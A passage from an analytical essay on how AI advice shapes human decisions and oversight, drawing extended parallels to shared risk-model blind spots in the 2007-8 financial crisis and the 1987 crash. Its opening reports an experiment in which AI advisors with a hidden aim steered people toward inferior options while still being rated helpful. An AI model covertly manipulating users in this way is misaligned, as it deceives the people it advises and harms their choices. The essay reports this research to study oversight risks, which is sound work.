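Advice can change a decision a great deal without changing the options a person considers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people faced everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three inferior ones, and participants gave their preferences before and after consulting an AI advisor. Some advisors had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. They raised preference for it by up to 38 points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and most participants still called them helpful.

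Participants could see the good option from the start, so the advisors did not succeed by hiding it. This danger is probably easier for oversight to handle than one where the overseer never sees the good option, because a second reviewer who looks at the same options can still prefer the good one.

*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) bases the claim in its title on four studies, in which a total of 1,305 participants faced a version of Newcomb's paradox, a thought experiment from decision theory. Box A always held one dollar. Box B held three dollars if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone.

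In the second study, 45.0% of participants took only Box B when they read that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 15.3% when they read that a random generator had filled the box. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no significant difference. Participants believed in the prediction, but no real one had been made. The researchers suggest that believing in the prediction ties people to the future it implies, so fewer futures seem open to them.

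That may be right, but the experiment didn't record which futures people considered, only which boxes they took and how accurate they thought the AI was. Someone could picture all four combinations of choice and contents and still take one box because they decided that people who do so tend to find three dollars in it. Many philosophers defend that reasoning. In another of the studies, which used everyday scenarios, predictions from a human expert had a somewhat larger effect than predictions from an AI, so the result is more about belief in prediction than about machines.

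Medical trials often don't measure how many options experts consider either, in their case because they focus on the quality of the final decision. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which critical care physicians chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. Some saw a single recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw options to avoid. The designers hoped that a warning would make physicians reconsider a risky plan. The main measure was an expert panel's rating of the final choice. That is the right measure for patients, but a physician who thought of only one good plan would score as well as one who compared ten and chose the same plan.

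### What one person considers

A few experiments do count what people come up with. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* reports one with 348 people who had held jobs with some responsibility for business strategy. They watched Kickstarter pitch videos for two startups, listed the pros and cons of each, and predicted which would do better. Vitaloop, which made a water bottle with a filter, later raised its money and sold through ordinary shops. Tidee, which made a charging and storage gadget for power sockets, did neither. Some participants had help from a chatbot, and some had only three minutes per startup.

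The researchers sorted every pro and con into ten categories, such as costs, market size and ease of imitation, and counted how many each person covered across two startups, for a maximum of 20. This is close to a count of the outcomes a person considered, because a con is usually a way the business could fail. People with the chatbot covered roughly three more categories, against an overall average of about five (a correlation of 0.45). Time pressure reduced the number of categories by a similar amount. People with the chatbot also wrote fewer points within each category.

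Part of the increase came from the study's design. The researchers told the chatbot to organise its pros and cons by criteria from earlier studies, and they scored participants' answers by the same criteria. A participant who copied the chatbot's list would have scored highly without thinking about the startups. Some copying seems likely, because chatbot users reported more information overload and felt less ownership of what they had written.

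Longer lists did not clearly lead to better predictions. Across the published groups combined, 65% of people with the chatbot picked Vitaloop, compared with 58% without it. The difference was not statistically significant, but a rough 95% interval runs from 3 points worse to 18 points better, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement. It also used only one pair of startups, so a chatbot that happened to favour water bottles would have seemed to improve predictions.

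The experiments mentioned at the start, in which teams with AI help listed more risks, suggest the same conclusion. They also relied on direct counts, though a trivial risk counted as much as a disastrous one.

AI can lengthen people's lists even while they stop thinking for themselves, as the film experiments suggest they do. Both happened to the reviewer in the power-cut example who read the tool's list first. Counting the items on the final list doesn't reveal which ones people missed because they relied on the tool. To find that out, researchers would have to check whether people with the tool still found the particular items it left out.

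The effect could also depend on what the tool requires its user to do. *Aristotle* is an AI system designed to augment business strategists rather than replace them. It structures how people formulate, test and refine their own theories about what will create value. *Beyond Black Boxes* describes its design and a randomised trial that compares it with general AI. Because the trial compares two AI tools, it can show whether the structure helps, but not whether people consider more with AI than without it.

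### What a whole group considers

AI advice may lengthen each expert's list of possible outcomes but shorten the group's combined list, if everyone ends up listing the same outcomes. The combined list matters more for a panel of overseers, because only one member needs to raise an outcome for the panel to consider it.

The startup experiment does not establish that chatbot users differed more from one another, so it does not show that AI widened the group's range as well. The researchers measured consensus by how close each person's list was to the average list, and found it was lower among people with the chatbot. But the average covered all participants, with and without the chatbot. If every chatbot user had submitted an identical list of twelve categories, each list would have been far from that average, and the measure would have shown low consensus despite their complete agreement.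 Longer lists also tend to lie further from the average because they contain more categories.

Studies that compare AI users with one another tend to find narrowing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of short stories access to ideas from a language model. Readers found those stories more creative and enjoyable than stories written without AI, but they were also more alike. Stories could become more alike on average while their range widened, though, if a few were stranger than anything written before.

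Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in science when they examined about 41 million papers for *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. Scientists who used AI published more and received more citations, but AI-assisted research covered a nearly 5% smaller range of topics. The study is observational, and the result is plausibly due to researchers who use AI gathering where data is already plentiful, because AI works best there. The study also measures only what scientists published, and they may have thought of other topics but dropped them as impractical.

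In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) describe an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which researchers believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that their AI tools can test. This is an argument and not an experimental finding, but the students with the pruned fault trees made much the same mistake. An overseer would make it too if they ran thousands of scenarios through a simulator that cannot represent weather and concluded that they had covered what might happen.

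The best evidence for widening comes from the board game Go. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook the best humans in 2016, players made better decisions and more often chose moves that nobody had played before in the same position. Those new moves also became more strongly associated with good play. Centuries of tradition had apparently kept professionals from playing some sound moves.

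This widens what a profession does, although a move that is new to the historical record can be copied by everybody the following season. Go is also unusually easy to learn from. The program has explored far more of the game than any human, the rules never change, and a player who tries a strange move soon finds out whether it worked. An overseer approving a rule for power cuts might wait years for the shortage that would test it, and the advisor may know less about the district's phone masts than the people who live there.

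Human analysts also differ in ways that AI agents so far do not. Breznau and colleagues gave many research teams the same data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and the teams' answers varied widely. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compares those teams with two AI coding agents. The human researchers' estimates leaned towards their own attitudes to immigration. When a prompt gave the agents an anti-immigration belief, their average estimates barely moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations.

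This is good for anyone who wants unbiased statistics, but it makes a range of views harder to get by asking the same agent to start from different beliefs, because the agents in this test still did much the same analysis. The agent in the farm trial was easy to steer, but its instructions named the option it should argue for, so whoever wrote them had to know that the option existed.

The farm trial used coin flips to give participants agents with different opinions, so the group's choices stayed varied even though most individuals followed their agent. This concealed how much a shared agent could narrow a group's choices. Ordinary users' agents are not assigned opinions this way, and when the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. They warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, and that reviews of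 AI safety could lose some of their independence in the same way.

If an analysis involves four decisions with two options each, there are 16 possible analyses. If analysts split evenly on every decision, about 6% of them would choose any particular combination. If each instead followed a shared default 86% of the time, independently on each decision, about 55% would carry out the same analysis (0.86⁴). This calculation is rough, because unaided analysts probably would not split evenly, since members of a profession share habits too, and people might resist an agent's unprompted preference more than they resisted one it was instructed to argue for. But a board that commissioned ten separate studies could easily receive five or six that used the same analysis, each by an analyst who regarded the conclusion as their own.

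## Why did banks share the blind spots of their risk models?

Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, banks relied on a few related models to judge what could go wrong, much as several analysts might rely on one AI agent. The models missed outcomes that later cost some banks tens of billions of dollars. Some of the people who built the models had said before the crisis that they didn't trust them.

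### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a given small probability over a given period. For example, a portfolio might be worth $100 million and have daily returns that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1%, or $1 million. Only 1% of a bell curve lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the portfolio's one-day 99% VaR is about $2.33 million. The owner should expect to lose more than that on two or three trading days a year.

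The VaR doesn't show how much more than that the portfolio could lose. If the bell curve is right, the average loss on the worst 1% of days is about $2.67 million. Now suppose that on half of those days, or one day in 200, the portfolio loses $40 million. The VaR is still $2.33 million, because losses exceed that amount on 1% of days in both cases, but the average loss on those days rises to about $21 million. A manager who sees only the VaR can't tell the two cases apart.

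A bank can also misestimate the standard deviation. In 2007 Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily moves followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the lifetime of the universe. Critics writing on VoxEU, an economics website, concluded that Goldman had grossly underestimated its standard deviations. The bell curve may also have been the wrong shape for these moves.

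Regulators helped spread these methods. In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed letting banks use their own models to measure market risk, and its later Basel II proposals extended the idea to other risks. Four years before the crisis, Daníelsson (2003) objected in *On the Feasibility of Risk Based Regulation* that such models look backward and assume a bank's own trades don't move prices. He thought this was fairly harmless for a single bank in calm times, but not in a crisis, when many banks sell at once.

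### From one correlation to a distribution of losses

The risk of a pool of loans depends on how likely each loan is to fail and on how many fail together. Banks and rating agencies estimated the second with a family of models called Gaussian copulas. *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) traces their use in finance to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who was trying to work out the terms on which banks could swap loans.

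Vasicek found a simple solution for a very large pool of equal loans, each with the same chance of default. Suppose that chance is 2% over five years, roughly what analysts expected of a company with a BBB credit rating. The calculation then goes like this:

1. Give every borrower a score for the value of its assets, drawn from a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.
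2. Count a borrower as defaulting if its score is below −2.05, because 2% of a bell curve lies below that point.
3. Make each score out of two parts, one that all the borrowers share and one that is the borrower's own. The shared part, M, stands for the state of the economy. The correlation, ρ, sets how much it counts: score = √ρ × M + √(1−ρ) × the borrower's own part.
4. Choose a state of the economy. The borrowers' remaining luck is now independent, so in a large pool the share that defaults is almost exactly each borrower's chance of default in that economy.
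5. Repeat this for every state of the economy, weighted by how likely it is. The result is a full distribution of losses.

With N for the share of a bell curve below a given point, and p for the chance of default, the probability that no more than a share x of the loans defaults is

P(L ≤ x) = N( (√(1−ρ) × N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ )

The table gives results from this formula for a default chance of 2%.

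| Correlation | Defaults in a middling economy | Defaults in a one-in-100 slump | Chance that over 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.0% | 3.4% | practically zero |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 8.2% | 1 in 28,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 17.6% | 1 in 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.1% | 34.5% | 1 in 40 |

The average default rate is 2% in every row. A higher correlation means fewer defaults in most periods and far more in the rare bad ones. At a correlation of 0.99, the pool behaves almost like a single loan, which is either repaid or defaults.

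This mattered most for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). The creator of a CDO buys a pool of loans or bonds and sells investors claims on it in slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after those below it have lost everything. Suppose the top tranche is safe until 20% of the pool defaults. At a correlation of 0.1 it looks almost riskless. If the correlation is 0.6 and the individual loans are unchanged, the tranche is slightly more likely to suffer a loss than a single loan in the pool is to default.

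### A nationwide fall in house prices

In the 2000s, banks had trouble selling the riskier tranches of mortgage-backed securities, so they pooled them into new CDOs. Rating agencies gave most of the resulting bonds triple-A ratings. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report, attributes this to the agencies' assumption that the pools were diversified, so that if one mortgage security failed, another was unlikely to fail at the same time. The commission compares this to treating slices of bread like independent coin flips, when one mouldy slice suggests that the rest of the loaf is mouldy too.

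The agencies had little evidence on how often such securities failed together. Gary Witt, a former manager at the rating agency Moody's, told the commission that his firm "made them up", setting the correlations by asking its analysts how closely related they thought the securities were. Moody's later used data, but from years when house prices were rising and few borrowers missed payments. Its method then implied that two mortgage securities were less closely linked than two securities backed by car loans or credit cards. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) reports that Standard & Poor's started in 2001 with a correlation of 0.3 for securities from the same sector, the figure it used for companies in the same industry.

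The blind spot came more from how people had set up and filled in the consequence model than from its central equation, the copula. The copula can represent a nationwide fall in house prices as a very bad value of the shared part, and with a high enough correlation it would have shown large losses. But Moody's CDO model took the existing rating of each mortgage security as given and did not examine the mortgages underneath, so nobody could enter a 20% fall in house prices and see what followed. Such a fall could affect the result only through the default rates and correlations, which people had estimated from years when house prices hadn't fallen nationwide.

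Witt proposed checking a few CDOs by examining the securities inside them. His superiors approved, but contractual disagreements stopped him from buying the software he needed. After house prices fell, Moody's raised its assumed correlations to two or three times their earlier level. By then Citigroup had lost $34 billion on mortgage CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

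### AIG's collateral calls

AIG, an insurance company, sold credit default swaps on the top tranches of CDOs. For a regular fee, it promised to cover the buyer's losses if a tranche defaulted. The swaps could also cost AIG money without any default. If the tranche's market value fell or a rating agency downgraded AIG, the buyer could demand collateral, meaning cash or other assets to hold as security. AIG also had to record the contracts' falling value as losses in its accounts.

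AIG's model estimated only losses from defaults. Its estimated chance of no loss was 99.85% in a scenario centred on the worst recession since the Second World War. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that AIG made no provision for falls in value, "a decision that would prove fatal". Some competing insurers did not face the same danger because regulations barred them from paying out before a real loss occurred.

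By the end of September 2008, AIG had handed over about $31.5 billion in collateral, and these cash demands brought the company down before defaults could. It first paid for an actual default, $15 million, in the last quarter of that year. The small payment doesn't prove that the model was right about defaults, because the government-backed rescue soon cancelled most of the contracts and nobody found out what AIG would eventually have paid on them.

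AIG had agreed to the collateral terms itself, so it knew this outcome was possible. *The Fall of AIG*, a post on the blog Crossing Wall Street, reports that the company knew its model wasn't designed to measure collateral calls. According to its lawyers, AIG decided in late 2005 to stop selling protection on new subprime CDOs because lending standards had slipped. But it continued to treat the contracts it had already sold as safe and did little to hedge them.

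Citigroup made a similar mistake with a different contract. It promised to buy short-term debt issued by CDOs if other investors stopped buying it. The committee that approved these promises judged them by the quality of the underlying assets and didn't consider that a general market panic might drive the other buyers away. Both companies had examined whether the assets would eventually pay out, but not whether either company would need a lot of cash before then.

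### Modellers who distrusted the model

MacKenzie and Spears say they found no "model dopes", their term for people who accept a model's output without thinking, among their interviewees. This counts against an obvious explanation for the shared blind spots, that bankers trusted their models too much. The study draws on 114 interviews with people who worked in or around the market for CDOs and credit default swaps, including 29 with "quants", the specialists who build and use banks' mathematical models.

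The interviews from before the summer of 2007 are the most valuable, because after a crisis anyone connected with a failed model has a reason to remember having doubts. Eight of these 29 interviews were with quants, five of whom gave an opinion of the copula. Four were critical, while the fifth, the most junior, praised its flexibility and speed but acknowledged that it tended to underestimate extreme events.

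One critic was promoting a rival model, but the other three had helped to develop the copula. One of the five called the copula "fundamentally flawed" and agreed with people who described it as an elaborate interpolation, a way of filling in prices between known ones.

The quants' main complaint was that they had to enter different correlations for different tranches of the same pool of loans. A pool should have one correlation, whichever tranche an analyst looks at, but to reproduce market prices they had to enter a higher one for the top tranche than for the middle ones. Some also objected that the copula didn't meet the usual standard for pricing derivatives, contracts whose value depends on some other asset. In their view, a good model sets the price at the cost of the trades that would cancel out the contract's risk. People accepted the copula's price because everybody else was using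 the same model with similar inputs.

The claim about attitudes before the crisis rests on only five people. Some of them may have been reacting to a market upset in May 2005, when the standard model briefly stopped working. But the three who had worked on the copula had good reason to defend it, and hindsight can't explain what they said in 2006 and early 2007.

### Why they kept using it

Critics of the copula had no adequate alternative to it until about 2005. Several then appeared, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched, a fairly small participant in the market. They argue that other banks kept the copula because firms used it, internally and with one another, for more than predicting losses.

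The risk model gave traders a common way to discuss the prices of CDOs, which are hard to compare. They ran the model backwards to find the correlation that would produce a given price. A hedge fund manager described how two sides could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening and work out a fair price the next morning, even if the market had moved overnight. This worked only if both used similar models. In 2004, J.P. Morgan tried to get everyone to adopt Vasicek's simple version, and a member of the team recalled hoping that, if everyone agreed, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not".

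The attempt failed because banks had programmed the copula differently. Two banks could enter the same correlation and get slightly different prices, and small differences could ruin a deal. By 2006 traders in the standard contracts were giving up on quoting correlations, although they still used them in complex deals. A common language therefore explains only part of why the copula survived, and pay and internal approval seem to have mattered more.

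Suppose a trader sells a ten-year contract for $100 million and the bank's model values it at $95 million. If accountants accept the valuation, the bank can record the $5 million profit on the first day, and it counts towards that year's bonus. Otherwise the bank might record $500,000 a year for ten years, by which time the trader will almost certainly have left. One quant said a model's main role in an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. Without it, he said, all the traders would go to competitors.

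Auditors became stricter about first-day profits after the 2001 collapse of Enron, an energy company that had recorded them freely. They wanted valuations based on figures observable in a market. In practice, they accepted correlations calculated from market prices using the copula, partly because other banks used the same model. Even at the bank with a radically different model, finance staff looked at the copula's figures for reference.

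Risk controllers, who limit how much risk traders can take, also used the standard model. Traders protect a position by making other trades that should gain value when it loses value, but the right size for those trades depends on the model. A trader with a better model could therefore have the right protection and still look reckless to them.

Each month, a service called Totem also sent trading desks a set of hypothetical CDOs to price, then sent back the other banks' prices without their names. A desk whose prices were too far from the average received no prices back. Accountants, auditors and risk controllers could see from the results how close their own traders' prices were to the rest of the market's. The simplest way to stay close to the average was to use the standard model with the usual inputs.

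The comparison could show whether banks agreed, but not whether they were all wrong. An organisation that checks its overseers' forecasts against those of other users of the same AI advisor would have the same problem.

Even if a quant persuaded everyone in the bank to try a better model, protective trades based on it could lose money for years, because prices would continue to follow the copula. The quant who described this problem in 2007 thought such a person would be long gone from the bank by the time events proved them right. J.P. Morgan's quants had developed the version of the copula that became standard, but the bank did not adopt it for its own valuations until about a year later, and did so because everyone else was using it.

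These are the interviewees' own explanations, and people who keep using a tool they dislike may prefer to blame their organisation. But the pressures they describe are specific, and several are documented, including the stricter attitude to first-day profits and the Totem service. A bank that ignored these pressures would have had trouble paying or keeping its traders.

### Surviving failure

On some days during the crisis, no correlation value would make the copula match market prices. Quants had usually assumed that creditors recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes, whatever the state of the economy. They changed that assumption so that recoveries fell in bad times. The model then worked again on most days, and banks kept it because traders, accountants and risk controllers already understood it.

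VaR also stayed in use. Lockwood (2015) argues in *Predicting the unpredictable* that VaR gives banks authority with regulators and the public by presenting the future as something experts can calculate. On this account, that makes other ways of preparing for uncertainty "less thinkable", including some that might work better against devastating losses nobody can foresee.

Lockwood argues that VaR leaves out some losses and that relying on it also makes people less likely to look for another way to prepare for them. This resembles the overseer who stops searching after reading a tidy list, except that here a whole industry and its regulators would stop. Lockwood is interpreting VaR's role and didn't measure how many alternatives risk managers considered with and without it.

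Banks also had a more practical reason to rely on these models. In a comment quoted by VoxEU, the risk manager Jan-Peter Onstwedder wrote that he fully recognised the faults of models based on the past, but still needed something "practical, objective, and understandable" for setting limits and starting discussions. He asked the critics to offer an alternative. Unlike a general sense of unease, VaR at least gives a firm a figure it can use for both purposes.

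### Incentives and leverage

Many people blame the crisis more on pay and borrowing than on models. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes a chain of CDO managers, bankers, rating agencies and guarantors who all earned fees based on the volume of securities sold. Deutsche Bank's former co-head of CDOs said it wasn't his job to decide whether the rating agencies' assumptions were correct. An internal Citigroup document warned that the bank paid its CDO traders for making deals regardless of later losses, which gave them a reason to underprice the bank's promises to buy CDO debt. If nobody had been paid to act on a better forecast, it might have changed little.

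Borrowing then multiplied the losses. An investor who puts up $5 and borrows $95 loses the entire $5 if the investment falls by 5%. Homebuyers borrowed to buy houses, CDOs issued debt to buy mortgage securities, and hedge funds borrowed to buy CDOs.

This explains much of the scale of the damage, but not why companies kept so much of the risk themselves. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS held on to top tranches of the CDOs they created, and AIG insured many others. The commission concluded that these firms had believed their own models. A trader might not care what happened after bonuses were paid, but a firm that understood the risk would have tried to sell it.

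The models also helped determine how much firms borrowed. Until a rule changed, Citigroup could use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against its promises to buy CDO debt. The models showed only a remote chance that it would ever have to buy the debt, so it didn't have to hold any capital against those promises. If a model missed a possible loss, the bank would have no capital ready for it. Because the models' blind spots allowed banks to borrow more, asking whether the blind spots or the leverage caused the crisis may not be very useful.

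The commission's conclusion is hard to reconcile with MacKenzie and Spears, who say the crisis came from resourceful people exploiting the models' role in ratings. Two interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still earn enough triple-A ratings. These pools were generally the riskiest. Another interviewee worked for a company that sold software for this.

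Both accounts may be right about different people. The sceptical quants mostly worked in derivatives departments, where billion-dollar losses were painful but not fatal. Other groups usually handled the mortgage CDOs that nearly destroyed their banks. In 2009 MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model the firm had used. He got a blank stare, because the firm had relied on the rating agencies' models. So the interviews show that sceptical experts can keep using a model they distrust, but they don't show that the people handling the most dangerous investments were sceptics.

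### Were the models misused?

The critics on VoxEU put more of the blame on how firms used the models. They point out that a risk figure is a forecast, often with a wide margin of error, but users treat it as a measurement. Staff need numbers that will convince a boss, a client or a regulator, and a single figure is more convincing than a range that shows the uncertainty.

Firms also turned these figures into strict limits, which can make even a fairly good model misleading. Suppose 100 bonds each have a 4% chance of default, and a model's estimates range from 2% to 6% but are correct on average. If a trader can buy only bonds with an estimate of 3% or less, the model will have underestimated the risk of every bond the trader buys. The critics call this error maximisation. It can happen without anyone cheating, and it gets worse as limits tighten and as more firms share a model.

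Better use of the models would probably have reduced the damage, but the interviews suggest it would have been hard to achieve. Auditors and risk controllers wanted one accepted figure, so the misuse was part of how banks normally used the model. Daníelsson describes a theoretical result in which a bank left alone would choose a precise risk-monitoring system, but may prefer a cruder one once regulators act on its output. Careful use also would not have solved the shortage of evidence about extreme events. The VoxEU critics count fewer than ten episodes of extreme international market turmoil in half a century, each apparently with a different cause.

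### Would sceptical overseers do better?

Organisations that use AI advisors often try to prevent overreliance by training people to question the output. The quants already questioned their models' output, but this changed little about their trading because the people who approved profits and positions expected them to use the standard model. An official who distrusts an AI advisor's forecast about a power cut could face the same difficulty. If the ministry, the utility and its insurer all accept the forecast, the official has to justify a delay to each of them with only a suspicion. Witt couldn't get the software even though he had his superiors' permission to investigate.

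The quants' scepticism also didn't help them identify what their models left out. The criticisms that MacKenzie and Spears report from before the crisis concern correlations, extreme events and mathematical theory, and none mentions falling house prices or collateral calls. MacKenzie and Spears recall that many of their early interviews were "suffused by a certain unease" that nobody could explain precisely. People can know that a model is incomplete without thinking of the particular outcome it omits, as with the mechanics who gave too little weight to the missing branches of the fault tree.

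Goldman Sachs's experience hints that using a different model can help more than distrusting the usual one. Goldman estimated the risks of mortgage CDOs from current market prices, while other banks and the rating agencies relied on past defaults. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may partly explain why Goldman began leaving the subprime market in late 2006 and came through the crisis almost unharmed. Lawsuits prevented them from interviewing the people involved, so this remains a hypothesis, and it concerns only one bank. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission describes how Goldman had also been betting against some mortgage securities for years, which gave it another reason to watch for trouble.

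AI advisors could become as hard to abandon as the copula if auditors, insurers and regulators come to expect their output. An organisation would then have to explain its advisor's output only where it differed from the standard advisor's. Error maximisation could also recur, because an AI agent that searches thousands of plans for one that an advisor rates as safe will tend to find plans whose dangers the advisor underestimates.

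The pressure to agree should be weaker outside finance, though. A trader has to predict what other people will pay, so a model that everyone uses can be a good guide to prices even when it is wrong about the loans. Whether a water pump fails doesn't depend on what other officials forecast, so an overseer who correctly predicts the failure can be proved right without everyone else agreeing first. Most overseers also don't earn a bonus as soon as they approve something, although many are under pressure to approve things quickly.

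An overseer can't inspect a chatbot's consequence model the way the quants could read the copula's equations and list its assumptions. But the overseer can ask it questions in ordinary language, such as what would happen if house prices fell by a fifth, or whether a contract could require cash before anyone defaults. Moody's CDO model had no input for house prices. The chatbot's answer may be wrong, and the overseer has to think of the question first, but asking it at least makes them consider the outcome.

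## When does acting on a forecast change the outcome?

Many outcomes, unlike the failure of a water pump, depend on what people do after they hear a forecast. The options market is a well-documented example, because traders used a theory about prices to decide what to pay.

### Pricing options with a formula

A call option is the right to buy an asset at a set price, known as the strike price, on or before a certain date, and a put option is the right to sell on the same terms. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton published a theory of what options should cost, and the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago the same year. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) examines how the theory affected the market it described.

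The theory relies on the fact that a trader can imitate an option by holding a mix of shares and cash (or debt) and adjusting it as the share price moves. If the imitation always pays the same as the option, the two should cost the same. Otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper one, sell the dearer one and keep the difference without taking any risk. For a simple call option on a share that pays no dividends, this gives

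C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = (ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2) × T) / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T.

Here S is the share price, K the strike price, r the interest rate, T the time left in years, and N the fraction of the area under a bell curve that lies below a given point. The share's volatility, σ, is the standard deviation of its yearly returns. With share and strike prices of $100, one year to go, no interest and 20% volatility, the option should cost $7.97.

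Traders can look up every input to the formula except the volatility, but they can work backwards from an option's market price to find the volatility that would produce it, much as CDO traders later did with the copula's correlation. In the model a share has one volatility, so options on the same share with the same expiry date should all give the same figure, whatever their strike prices.

This gave traders a way to look for bargains. If one option implied a volatility of 25% and another 18%, they sold the first and bought the second, and their trades pushed the two prices closer together. Black sold sheets of the model's prices that traders could consult on the exchange floor. Economists tested the model by checking whether options with different strike prices implied the same volatility, so these trades removed discrepancies that would have been evidence against it. From the mid-1970s,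 market prices moved closer to the model's prices.

MacKenzie regards this as the strongest form of performativity. When using a model makes the world fit it less well, he calls it counterperformativity.

Performativity can sound more remarkable than it is. A market consists of what people do in it, so any theory that traders use becomes part of the market, but this explains very little. MacKenzie rejects the much more surprising claim that any formula could come true with enough authority behind it. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, people using the formula would have kept losing money until they gave it up. The formula lasted partly because it was a good way to price options.

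The claim to test is that using the formula moved prices closer to its predictions than they would have moved anyway. MacKenzie acknowledges that comparing prices before and after can't settle this, because other changes also made real markets more like the frictionless one in the model. In those years, US brokers stopped charging fixed commissions, credit for buying shares became easier to get, and communications became faster. The bargain hunting is better evidence because it is a specific way for the formula's use to affect prices.

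### The crash of October 1987

Portfolio insurance used the same theory to protect investment funds. A fund could insure against a fall in share prices by buying put options, but exchanges offered them only for fairly short periods and for well-established markets. Many funds instead imitated a put option by selling shares as prices fell.

Suppose a fund wants to protect shares priced at $100 from falling below that level for a year, again with 20% volatility and no interest. Under the formula, the fund should keep 54% of the shares and hold the rest of its money in cash. If the price soon drops to $90, it should keep only about 33%, and at $80 about 15%.

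The calculation assumes that the fund can sell without pushing the price down. That is reasonable for one fund, but by 1987 formal portfolio insurance programmes covered about $100 billion, roughly 3% of the stock market's value, according to *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002). The market fell by around 10% between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October. The programmes called for about $12 billion of sales over those days, but the funds sold only about $4 billion, leaving a large backlog when trading opened on Monday.

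That day the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. The S&P 500 lost about 20%, while futures contracts on the same index, which should have moved in step with it, lost 29%. Trading in many shares stopped working properly, so the funds couldn't make the steady adjustments their insurance depended on.

Since the crash, options with low strike prices, which protect against a severe fall, have implied higher volatility than others on the same asset, a pattern traders call the volatility skew. The skew contradicts the original model. If portfolio insurance helped cause the crash and the crash caused the skew, then using the theory made the market fit it less well.

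The official inquiry by the Brady Commission attributed the size and speed of the fall to portfolio insurance and similar techniques. Danielsson and Shin add that the 3% figure almost certainly understates the pressure to sell, because many other investors had less formal plans to sell if prices fell. But the skew doesn't prove that using the theory made it less accurate. Traders who had just lived through a one-day fall of a fifth would probably have paid more for protection against another one, whatever had caused the first.

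### Risk from inside the system

Danielsson and Shin distinguish risks that come from outside a system from endogenous risk, which people create or amplify by reacting to the system and to one another. They illustrate it with London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently soon after it opened in June 2000. When the bridge moved, pedestrians all shifted their weight at the same moment to keep their balance, which made it move more. In later tests, the swaying increased only slightly until 156 people were on the bridge, then rose sharply when ten more stepped on.

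The engineers had apparently assumed that thousands of people walking at random would cancel out one another's sideways steps. Danielsson and Shin accuse financial risk managers of a similar mistake: treating risk as a "game against nature", like forecasting the weather, which doesn't respond to the forecast. The outcome of a roulette wheel doesn't depend on the bets, so a gambler can learn the odds from past spins. Danielsson and Shin argue that markets in a crisis are more like poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do.

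VaR limits can set off the same kind of loop. Suppose the earlier $100 million portfolio, with a daily volatility of 1% and a VaR of $2.33 million, is already at the firm's VaR limit. If volatility doubles, so does the VaR, and the firm has to sell half the portfolio to get back to the limit.

If only one firm does this, nothing else need happen. But suppose many identical firms hold the same assets and have the same limit, and every $1 million that each of them sells adds 0.01 percentage points to daily volatility. (These numbers are invented, and they leave out the losses from falling prices.)

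| Step | Daily volatility | Each firm's VaR before selling | What each firm can keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 1% | $2.33 million | $100 million |
| Volatility doubles | 2% | $4.66 million | $50 million |
| After the first sales | 2.5% | $2.91 million | $40 million |
| After the second sales | 2.6% | $2.42 million | $38.5 million |
| Where it settles | 2.62% | $2.33 million | $38.2 million |

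The original shock justified selling $50 million per firm, but each firm ends up selling almost $62 million. If sales had three times as much effect on volatility, each firm would be left with only about $23 million. The 2% estimate was correct when the risk managers made it but became too low because everyone acted on it.

British regulators responded to this danger after the attacks of September 2001. For several weeks they suspended a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market, because enforcing it could have made many insurers sell shares at the same time.

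AI could plausibly strengthen the loop if many firms rely on tools built on the same model. Trading agents as consistent in their choices as the coding agent in the farm trial might all sell together, and faster than people would. A more capable tool might predict the other firms' sales, which standard VaR doesn't, but that wouldn't necessarily help, because a firm that expects a rush to sell has good reason to go first. Different limits or different reasons to sell across firms would calm the market, but a shared AI tool doesn't provide either.

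### Models that change their own data

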